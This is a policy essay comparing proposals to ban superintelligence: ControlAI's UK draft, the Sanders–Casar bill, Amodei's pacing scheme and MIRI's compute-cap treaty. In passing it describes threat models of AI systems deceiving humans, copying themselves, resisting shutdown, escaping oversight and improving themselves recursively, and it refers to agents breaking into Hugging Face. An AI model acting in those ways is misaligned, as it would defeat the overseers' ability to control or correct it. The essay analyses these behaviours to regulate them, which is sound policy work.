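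The lasting damage is hard to measure, and the letter did not make slowing down unthinkable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Waiting for certainty is also risky. Segerie himself expects no sharp break between current models and superintelligence and no great warning beforehand, so he wants red lines in place before the point of no return. Governments can lift a ban that came too early, though they would lose some benefits and credibility, but they may not be able to repair the results of one that came too late. GPT-3 is therefore a good reason to tie a ban to a particular danger and make it easy to revise, but a poor reason to wait for a disaster.

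### How campaigners use the distinction

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* contrasts superintelligence with innovative AI tools, which it says may bring health and prosperity. It calls for a ban on superintelligence that governments could lift only with scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the campaign began on 22 October 2025. The statement has gathered more than 70,000 signatures. Distinguishing superintelligence from AI tools helped attract people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

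The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, its president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached this figure by subtracting the 5% who were happy with unregulated development, and so counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. The 64% is better evidence of support for the statement.

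Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the US government, objected that any real version of the policy would be much less appealing to sign. He expected a worldwide ban to require a global body with enormous power, and he could not see how existing research would continue if developers had to prove safety first. Tegmark answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to regulate. Tegmark is right that people can sensibly oppose something before they have drafted a law against it, but Ball is also right about regulation, because an inspector can recognise a child at work far more easily than a training run that will end in superintelligence.

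The statement also omits the systems between tools and superintelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were not superintelligent, but few people would call them tools. A signatory could reasonably want to ban such agents, regulate them or leave them alone.

Miotti writes more explicitly that a ban is "not about AI in general", and he considers AI vital for defence, science and the economy. He describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. ControlAI has given congressional offices a draft bill intended to prohibit superintelligence while allowing other AI development to continue. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and prevent others from building it, without a global regulator.

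Hunt uses the distinction more loosely. He supports a moratorium on superintelligence, but he also wants "targeted regulation to the most powerful models posing the greatest risks", which would include models already on sale. He argues that Britain can do this without regulating the whole economy, much as it set standards for in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s. The two policies are compatible, but Parliament would have to write a separate rule for each.

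### Prohibition or pacing

Amodei would also leave most AI alone, but he wants to slow its most advanced developers, whereas Miotti wants to forbid what they are trying to build. Amodei's slowdown, which he calls pacing, does not mean halting training. His September 2026 essay proposed three steps: each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

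On 30 November Amodei added principles for legislation. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes them at length. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. It could also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company with a much more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The rules would apply only to frontier companies, and Amodei did not propose values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

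Neither scheme would affect a hospital that uses a program to read X-rays. Amodei's would affect Anthropic and OpenAI immediately, because it covers the models they are training now. Miotti's prohibition would affect them only when their work approached superintelligence, or earlier if the law also restricted precursors to superintelligence. In the long run, though, Miotti's is much stricter, because Amodei's rules would let a developer build superintelligence after passing every test and waiting long enough.

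Pacing is therefore mostly conditional regulation rather than a red line. Amodei comes closest to proposing a prohibition when he discusses what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt this. The waiting period is meant to prevent it while leaving companies free to use AI for routine work such as writing code to filter data.

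Miotti objects that a slower route to superintelligence still leads to superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Senator Bernie Sanders on a bill for a permanent ban, responded to Amodei in much the same way. Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that if the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain, but delays this short would help only if researchers were already close to solving the problem of control.

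Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also considers a pause infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and wants a pause in AI research followed by an attempt at an international deal, while Miotti sees no technical solution in sight. Supporters of pacing and supporters of prohibition disagree more about how long safety research will take than about ordinary tools. Both schemes would need inspectors at many of the same companies. They differ most over what a regulator should do when a developer has passed the tests and wants to continue.

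### Does a red line need a clear trigger?

People need to be able to tell when someone has crossed a red line, whether it is narrow or broad. On the forum LessWrong, the user habryka told Segerie that the Global Call's examples don't make this possible. To habryka, a red line means an identifiable threshold followed by drastic action. Models arguably already give some help with weapons of mass destruction, governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and models are gradually getting better at self-replication tests with no obvious stopping point. The critic then made up three bad red lines, against AI that threatens many jobs, gives inaccurate information or takes water from places that are short of it, and could not see how they differed in form from the campaign's examples.

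Segerie answered that negotiators should settle the exact wording. He agreed that the behavioural lines have grey areas but said people can agree on a threshold even if none exists in nature. In aviation and nuclear power, he said, regulators pick a number, such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. He argued that the number could have been ten times higher or lower, as long as everyone works to the same limit.

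Segerie is right that an arbitrary limit can be a good one. Speed limits are arbitrary, and drivers know when they are breaking them. Aviation regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft system to be about one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers can estimate that chance from tests of parts and long records of flights. But nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Among the stricter lines Segerie suggested was a ban on systems with a "non-trivial probability of killing everyone", as judged by a panel of experts. Such a panel could reach a decision, but a developer could not predict it by taking a measurement.

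Some of his other suggestions are better. One comes from OpenAI's safety framework and applies when AI speeds up research so much that, for several months in a row, progress equivalent to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic has used a similar test based on the best model's effective computing power, which is adjusted for better algorithms. It estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one would mean growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but a company can track what they measure. With OpenAI's version, however, the clearest proof arrives only after the acceleration has been going on for months.

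habryka is right about the campaign's examples as published, but negotiators could fix many of them, as Segerie says. The criticism also applies to a shorter list. Segerie pointed out that superintelligence is just as vague, and that developers might reach it gradually without anyone noticing a threshold. A precise trigger also wouldn't fix the critic's invented red lines. Unemployment would still be a bad subject for a worldwide ban even if negotiators specifically forbade AI that raises it above 10%. They have to decide which harms deserve a red line before they choose how to measure them.

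### Harms that ordinary systems already cause

A narrow list leaves out much of the harm AI already does to people. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* begins its case for urgency with large-scale scams and humanlike agents that manipulate people or make them dependent, with especially severe effects on children. Parents and fraud victims may wonder why diplomats should spend their time on systems that don't exist yet.

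Supporters of a narrow list reply that other law can deal with these harms. The World Economic Forum experts say red lines are not meant to cover every kind of undesirable behaviour. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that American common law, which judges develop case by case, already lets people seek compensation for harm done by AI. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He also says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

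Other law can deal with many of the harms that a narrow red line omits. A family can sue the maker of a chatbot that has hurt their child, and a legislature can tighten the rules without waiting for a treaty. Other law helps less when the victim has nobody to take to court. A fraudster may be in another country, and a government that uses AI for surveillance may also control the judges. Those cases need cooperation between police forces or pressure under human rights law, and a treaty on superintelligence would provide neither. The argument also depends on other law remaining available. Ball's own proposal would stop American states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years, which would leave more of these harms to the courts.

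## How draft laws define the systems they would ban

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented Parliament with a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill with the same aim about two weeks later. The sponsors of both bills say they want to keep useful AI, but the bills would also restrict systems well below superintelligence, including some that most people would call tools.

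Neither bill is close to becoming law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely passes (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The British government will not support it but may take narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The American bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November (HK01, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*), but President Trump could still veto a new version. Both bills would also oblige their governments to seek a worldwide ban, so their definitions could end up in a treaty draft.

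### Superintelligence as power over the state

The May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or surroundings "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This covers chatbots, spam filters and thermostats that learn a household's habits, but not ordinary thermostats, whose developers fixed the response to every temperature. The broad definition does little harm by itself, since merely making an AI system would not break the law, but it allows the later restrictions to apply to almost any modern software that learns.

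Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, or make them ineffective. The definition does not require a system to be cleverer than people, good at many tasks or able to act alone. A program that could disable military and police networks might qualify even if it did nothing else and ran only when an enemy officer started it. That program would be a tool under Aguirre's definition because it is narrow. The draft also joins the four authorities with "and", so a court would have to decide whether the definition covers a system that could defeat only the police.

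Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool, able to improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, according to Pinsent Masons. None of these abilities appears in clause 3. An earlier amendment he supported was closer to this description. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A system had to meet all three conditions, and to act autonomously. Clause 3 is harder to evade, since keeping a person in control of a system doesn't exempt it, but it fits less well with a campaign that promises to leave tools alone.

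ControlAI wrote the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It released the bill the day before Sobel presented it (MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026)). The definition Pinsent Masons quote from the introduced bill differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities", which makes no obvious legal difference. The introduced bill also keeps the monitoring of precursors, the new criminal offences and the duty to seek an international agreement. The clause numbers and details below come from the May draft, and Parliament's text may differ on smaller points.

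### Precursors in the British draft

Most of the draft deals with three kinds of precursor: resources, skills and "accelerants", which are research aims.

The resource is computing power from chips designed mainly for AI. The draft sets no numerical limit. The Home Secretary would choose important suppliers, who would have to record who uses their chips, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose. A hospital that rented chips to train a program that reads scans could therefore appear in a register, although it would not need permission. Every supplier, chosen or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

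The Home Secretary would have to list four skills:

- **Hacking:** gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- **Manipulation:** getting people to do things likely to cause serious harm to themselves or others, or to endanger the public.
- **Acquiring money:** obtaining or controlling enough of it to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- **Developing high-risk technology:** designing, producing, modifying or procuring things that endanger the public, such as biological weapons or robots that can hurt people.

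The definition of manipulation counts psychosis and prolonged social isolation as serious harm, so it could apply to a companion chatbot that cuts its user off from other people. It excludes opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression. It would probably not cover a propaganda bot that changed only what people thought.

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it *independently*, meaning without a person having meaningful control over the important steps. A person may still play a nominal part, supply resources or carry out the system's instructions. For example, an AI that a security firm uses to test a bank's network can hack independently if it can find a weakness, write the attack and get in after a single instruction to start, but not if it can only suggest attacks for an expert to choose and adapt. A system that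 has someone mix chemicals on its orders is still acting independently, because it is directing the work.

The test concerns what a system *can* do without meaningful human direction. A company could not avoid it by having an employee approve every step if the system would work just as well without the employee. This largely prevents evasion through scaffolds, if inspectors test a model with a scaffold attached. The draft would let them examine a system's interfaces and tools, but it does not specify whether they may add new ones.

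The only accelerant on the initial list is automated AI research, meaning the aim of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research "with material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Because this definition depends on how people work, regular human approval would keep AI-assisted research legal, whereas such approval makes no difference to whether a system can hack independently. The definition also covers the design of AI chips, so a chip company would have to approve its layout software's work stage by stage.

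### Offences and precautions

Clause 7 bans anyone from intentionally working on superintelligence or on anything designed to help bring it about, including any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills. A company that trained a model to be better at breaking into networks autonomously would commit the same offence as one that tried to build a system to overthrow the government. It could not cite the work's benefits, a voluntary safety code or a wider research project as a defence.

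An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is more, and the court would normally have to order the model and related data, code and equipment destroyed. Intentionally pursuing an accelerant would carry the same penalties. The offences would bind the government too, so the intelligence services could not legally train a better hacking agent.

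Recklessness is also enough for a conviction. If a developer's work leads to a material improvement in one of the skills, the court presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. It then asks whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have gone ahead.

To avoid such improvements, developers would have to take precautions set by the Home Secretary. They would have to filter training data, make sure training did not reward the four skills, and watch for other abilities that might carry over into those skills. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threat each precaution addressed and why the rules went no further than necessary, and review this explanation at least every six months. The burden on each developer would have to match the risk.

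The precautions should require very little work from the maker of a scan-reading program, but they could require a great deal from a company such as London-based Google DeepMind, because a model that gets better at programming tends to get better at hacking too. Unless developers learned to improve one ability without the other, the precautions would stop much of the work on general models in Britain long before anyone came close to superintelligence. A developer that ignored them would face a fine, but the draft sets no amount and attaches the fine to the wrong subsection, an error Parliament could easily correct.

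The draft is much more lenient towards existing models. Deploying or operating a system is an offence only if it is superintelligent, so people in Britain could go on using today's chatbots. They could also use better ones if the developer did all the work abroad. If one of the four skills approached a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could restrict a system for up to six months at a time, even if its operator had broken no rule.

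### The Sanders–Casar bill

The full text of the American bill has been public since its introduction as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the announcement on 3 September, before the text was released, and the sponsors changed their description of superintelligence between the announcement and the introduction.

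*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence as either AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or AI with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also counted if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The second definition would very probably have covered models already on sale, since even o3 was strong in both generality and intelligence by Aguirre's tests.

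By 23 September the sponsors had made the comparison with humans stricter. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes their new definition, an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. A model that only equals people no longer qualifies, and neither does one that beats them in a minority of fields. Whether existing models still qualify depends on whether a court compares them with average adults or with specialists. The best models now outdo an average adult at most written tasks, but specialists still do better at many of them. The definition as quoted doesn't specify which comparison applies, a strange omission when a person could go to prison for 20 years.

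The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and this ban matters more for current models. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. Reason quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and names hacking as another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. HK01 also mentions evading shutdown commands.

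Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. It cites the sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which says that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, but its reading is hard to dispute. Casar seems to intend at least part of this result, since he said in the same release that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons or to replace humans in developing new AI. He also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, a term the present bill uses once without defining it.

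The House bill would also impose a separate pause on advanced models, which it generally identifies by the computing power used to train them. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these models, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Existing products could apparently stay on the market during the pause, but only if they displayed none of the banned traits.

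The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the 20-year sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unconnected with a company, if they broke the law recklessly. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

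### Five systems under both bills

The table below applies the British draft and the American bill to five kinds of system. The press has mostly paraphrased the traits that the American results depend on, so the bill's exact wording could change some of those results.

| System | British draft | American bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protein-structure predictor | Free: it does not "design" anything | Free, unless its help with weapons amounts to "uplift" |
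| Driving system | Free: it drives vehicles but does not "design, produce, modify or procure" them | Free: it is far from exceeding humans in "most domains" |
| General chatbot | Legal to use, but restricted in development: "material improvement" | Probably banned, for example if it can deceive humans |
| Coding agent used in AI research | Banned if it works with "material autonomy" | Banned: "automate or greatly accelerate" |
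| Genome-design model | Free while scientists keep "meaningful human direction or control", otherwise restricted in development | Banned if it gives "uplift" to the design of biological weapons |

**The protein-structure predictor** is the easiest case, because a program such as AlphaFold designs nothing and leaves every decision to a scientist. In Britain, its developer might appear in a chip supplier's register. An American prosecutor could argue that the program gives uplift because knowing a toxin's structure helps someone make a weapon, but the same argument would apply to a biochemistry textbook.

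**The driving system** constantly makes its own decisions, but neither bill treats autonomy alone as an offence. The British draft mentions vehicles that can cause physical harm, but only when describing a dangerous ability to design them. Software that designed such vehicles without human direction would be closer to being banned than software that drives them.

**The chatbot** could stay on sale under the British draft, which mainly regulates the next version. Its maker could not deliberately make the model better at independent hacking or harmful manipulation, and would have to take precautions against doing so by accident. The American ban also covers possession. Almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one, so if the capacity to deceive humans is enough to trigger the ban, a person with a downloaded model on a laptop might be breaking the law. Congress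 probably does not want that result, and a court might interpret the ban more narrowly.

Under the British draft law, whether a coding agent is allowed depends on how people use it. An engineer at an AI company could let the agent write the code while choosing the experiments and approving each stage. Much current practice already gives agents more independence than that. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that, by August 2026, AI systems at Anthropic were completing 26% of internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Doing such work in London would seriously risk breaking the law. The rule on AI research would not stop a web designer from using the same agent to repair a shop's website.

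The web designer would also have a problem in the United States, because the ban applies to what the agent can do, regardless of how it is used. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. As Reason observes, people could argue about whether that means AI "greatly" accelerates research, but applying the word "automate" requires no such judgement.

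**The genome-design model** proposes new genetic sequences, and the two bills differ most in principle over how to treat it. Under the British draft, a model that needs an expert to choose the target, sort through its suggestions and test them does not count as able to develop weapons independently. The draft would not ban such a model even if the expert were a terrorist. If a model could turn a one-line request into a working design for a pathogen, the person would contribute almost nothing, and improving that ability would become an offence. The American bill uses the word "uplift", which does not require independence. It would therefore cover a model that merely helps an expert, which is what worries biosecurity researchers about today's specialised tools.

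The British draft restricts frontier companies but mostly keeps to the superintelligence-only position, and its independence test leaves out some dangerous tools. The American bill has a similar title but adds a capability-based ban that depends little on whether a system is a tool or an agent.

### Telling in advance what the law forbids

People can obey a criminal law only if they can tell beforehand what it forbids. The LessWrong post *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* argues that proposals to ban any AI that leads to catastrophe fail this test. Nobody can be sure that such a ban applies to a system until the catastrophe has begun, when prosecution is useless.

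Both bills avoid the crudest version of this mistake by referring to what a system *can* do, so a prosecutor would not have to wait until the system did it. But a developer still needs to know before training starts whether the finished model will be able to subvert the armed forces or disempower humanity, and no accepted test measures either ability. Experts could study simulated attacks and still disagree, and a jury would have to decide between them.

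Courts already apply vague standards. In Britain, driving is dangerous if it falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and juries apply that rule without a numerical definition. They can do so because they know what ordinary driving looks like and there have been many earlier cases. Nobody has comparable experience with systems that can overthrow a state, and the first clear case might do so much damage that no court could hear another.

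The British precursor clauses are a serious attempt to solve this problem. A company would measure whether training had improved a model's ability to hack, instead of predicting whether the model could defeat the army. It could run the same hacking tests before and after training, and the Home Secretary could publish thresholds for the results. The presumption about recklessness connects the measurement to the ban by treating a material improvement as evidence that the developer was taking a substantial risk.

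This still leaves much uncertainty. An improvement is material if a qualified person would consider it meaningful, and the official thresholds are evidence but "not conclusive evidence". ControlAI had a good reason not to make them conclusive, because companies would otherwise train their models to score just below the limit. But a developer whose model passes every official test might still face a charge. Developers would also have to consider abilities they had not tried to create, since improvements in general programming can later lead to improvements in hacking.

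The clauses also cover tools, because the abilities that can be measured early are ones that ordinary products have. An automated trading program, for example, controls financial assets with almost no human involvement, and a successful one earns enough to pay for servers and staff. On a literal reading of the clauses, the program has the skill of acquiring money independently, and a bank that deliberately made it more profitable would be committing an offence that carries a life sentence.

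The bank could argue that a listed skill must be one whose improvement experts could reasonably regard as a sign that superintelligence is closer, and that better trading in a single market is hardly such a sign. However, the draft seems to apply this condition to each skill in general rather than to each product, and it orders the Home Secretary to list all four skills. Taking proportionate precautions would help the bank only with the lesser offence of failing to take them. Parliament could protect the trading program by exempting systems that work in only one field, but that would also exempt a biology model that could design a pathogen on its own.

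### Software that copies itself or refuses to stop

Bans on particular behaviours can be too broad in another way. Many lists of red lines include self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and loose definitions of these behaviours would also cover some ordinary software.

A carelessly worded ban on AI that copies or improves itself could include evolutionary algorithms, which look for good designs by imitating natural selection. To design an antenna, for example, the program starts with random shapes, scores them, discards the worst, makes altered copies of the best and repeats this over many generations, without a person approving each copy. A ban on AI that ignores commands to stop could likewise include some industrial controllers. If someone tries to switch off a reactor's cooling pumps while the reactor is hot, a well-designed controller keeps them running because stopping them immediately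 would be dangerous.

Supporters of these red lines can reply that the problem lies in the wording. The evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs within the memory that the engineer gave it, and does not install itself on other people's computers. The engineer authorised this copying by starting the program. The controller follows a rule that its designers chose, and operators can shut it down by the proper procedure. A ban could therefore cover only systems that spread to computers nobody assigned to them, or that defeat a shutdown command from a person entitled to give one. The Beijing scientists' line already exempts copying done with explicit human approval and assistance.

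The reply holds up well for the British draft, which does not list self-replication or resistance to shutdown among its precursors. Under that draft's definition, a controller that follows fixed rules is not an AI system. The reply holds up less well for the American bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a ban that extends to systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", and "subverting" at least suggests defiance of someone's authority. But the trait of modifying its own functions, in Roll Call's paraphrase, could describe a controller that adjusts its own settings or a shop's recommendation system that retrains every night. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence might exclude such products if courts applied it to each system separately. It would not protect them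 if any system with a listed trait is automatically illegal, as Reason reads the bill.

More careful wording can create a loophole, however. If a ban applies only to copying without authorisation, an AI company could give its agents standing permission to copy themselves whenever a task requires it. The agents could then do what the red line was meant to prevent. To close the loophole, negotiators would have to define valid permission, for example by requiring a named person to approve each new copy and the computer it will run on. The antenna engineer would then need a separate exemption, because nobody can approve each of the millions of shapes a search produces.

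## Training compute as the boundary between banned and permitted systems

The British and American bills define the systems they ban by what those systems can do, which a developer cannot know for certain until training has finished. Other drafters would ban training runs that exceed a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Counting operations before training

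A developer can estimate training compute before renting a single chip. The usual rule is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

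6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

An inspector who distrusts the developer's figures can estimate training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed for 30 days would perform about 10²⁵ operations.

Training compute has also been a fair guide to general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Ability appeared to rise by about the same amount each time training compute grew tenfold. The scale reduces each model to one number, so it cannot show that a model is good at programming but poor at reading maps.

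### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposed treaty based on training compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025 and later revised it. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they chose compute as the best available substitute.

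The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and an inspector has to prove only how many operations the training took. The limits are:

- **Up to 10²² operations:** anyone may train a model without approval.
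- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** the developer must report the code, the data and the expected number of operations beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing and check that it uses only methods from an approved list.
- **Above 10²⁴:** states must ban the training run.
- **Further training of a finished model:** states must ban it above 10²³.

GPT-3 would fall in the monitored range. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and training it again would be illegal. The MIRI researchers set the ban slightly below the leading models of August 2025 to leave a margin for better training methods. They call their numbers guesses that need more study.

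The lower limit of 10²² operations is meant to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform that many operations. Clusters of more than sixteen chips would have to move to declared sites where inspectors could monitor them. Someone trying to cheat with only sixteen chips would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations.

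Existing models could stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The MIRI researchers consider it impossible to stop people from using downloaded copies but feasible to stop them from making large changes to the models. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further. The draft's rounded figures for the two models differ by about 10²⁴ operations, so a similar project would probably exceed the limit of 10²³.

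However, the training limits do not apply to scaffolds, because adding one leaves the model unchanged. This gap was easier to accept in 2025 than after the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The MIRI researchers say that once running a model could cause a catastrophe, or the model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. Their draft concentrates on training because they assume that states will act before then.

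Narrow applications can get exemptions. The treaty's technical body could let developers of self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision, or approve smaller runs by default. Its director-general would judge which activities were safe, but either the United States or China could veto the decision. The earlier version on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. It also treated 30 days of silence as approval for a monitored run. The revision makes permission harder to get but gives the two leading AI powers more reason to trust the system.

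The draft restricts research because a limit on computing power alone would let developers make progress through better methods. The version on the book's website covers:

- better methods for building frontier models, or more efficient ways of developing and using AI;
- training spread over many sites, or designed for ordinary consumer computers;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
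- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international office would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research. The MIRI researchers intend to spare safe, specialised AI, but a method that reduces the compute needed to train a medical program may do the same for a general model. They admit the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

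### Earlier compute caps

In 2023, before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision was a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold agreed by the parties. They also proposed emergency plans, whistleblower protection and talks on an agency to enforce the treaty. This design is simpler than MIRI's, and it fits the promise to leave ordinary AI alone as long as the threshold stays high. ControlAI's 2026 bill monitors computing power but sets no such threshold.

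Aguirre's 2025 scheme limits training to 10²⁷ operations, a much higher ceiling than MIRI's, and limits running a system to 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. The second limit is meant to stop developers from compensating for a smaller model by running it with enormous computing power, which MIRI's training limits do not prevent. The scheme would regulate systems within these limits according to their autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it relies less on one number to separate dangerous systems from tools.

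The three designs rely on the compute threshold to different degrees. MIRI's draft sets it low enough to keep developers well away from superintelligence, so it also bans a good deal of harmless training. In Aguirre's design, the threshold is a last barrier above other rules, which a dangerous model would also have to get past.

### Harmless models above the limit, dangerous models below it

The number of operations measures how much computation a developer used to train a model, but not what the model learned. The table applies MIRI's limits to GPT-3 and two invented models, one that only translates and one that only designs pathogens. The pathogen model's tokens are letters of genetic code.

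| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MIRI's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Translation model | 20 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
| Pathogen-design model | 1 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |

The translation model is a tool by any of the earlier definitions, but its maker would need an exemption. The pathogen-design model took 400 times fewer operations to train, and nobody would have to report it. Whether small models can already be this dangerous depends on facts about biology and hacking that the formula doesn't include.

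How bad these errors are depends on the purpose of the red line. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI mainly want to prevent superintelligence from taking control, and they think humanity could probably survive other AI catastrophes, including biological attacks. They would therefore see missing a small pathogen-design model as a limitation of the treaty, while a supporter of capability-based coverage would see it as a serious failure, because the model crosses a line that the treaty ought to enforce. Neither side has much reason to ban the translation model. Scher and his colleagues accept unnecessary bans of that kind because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

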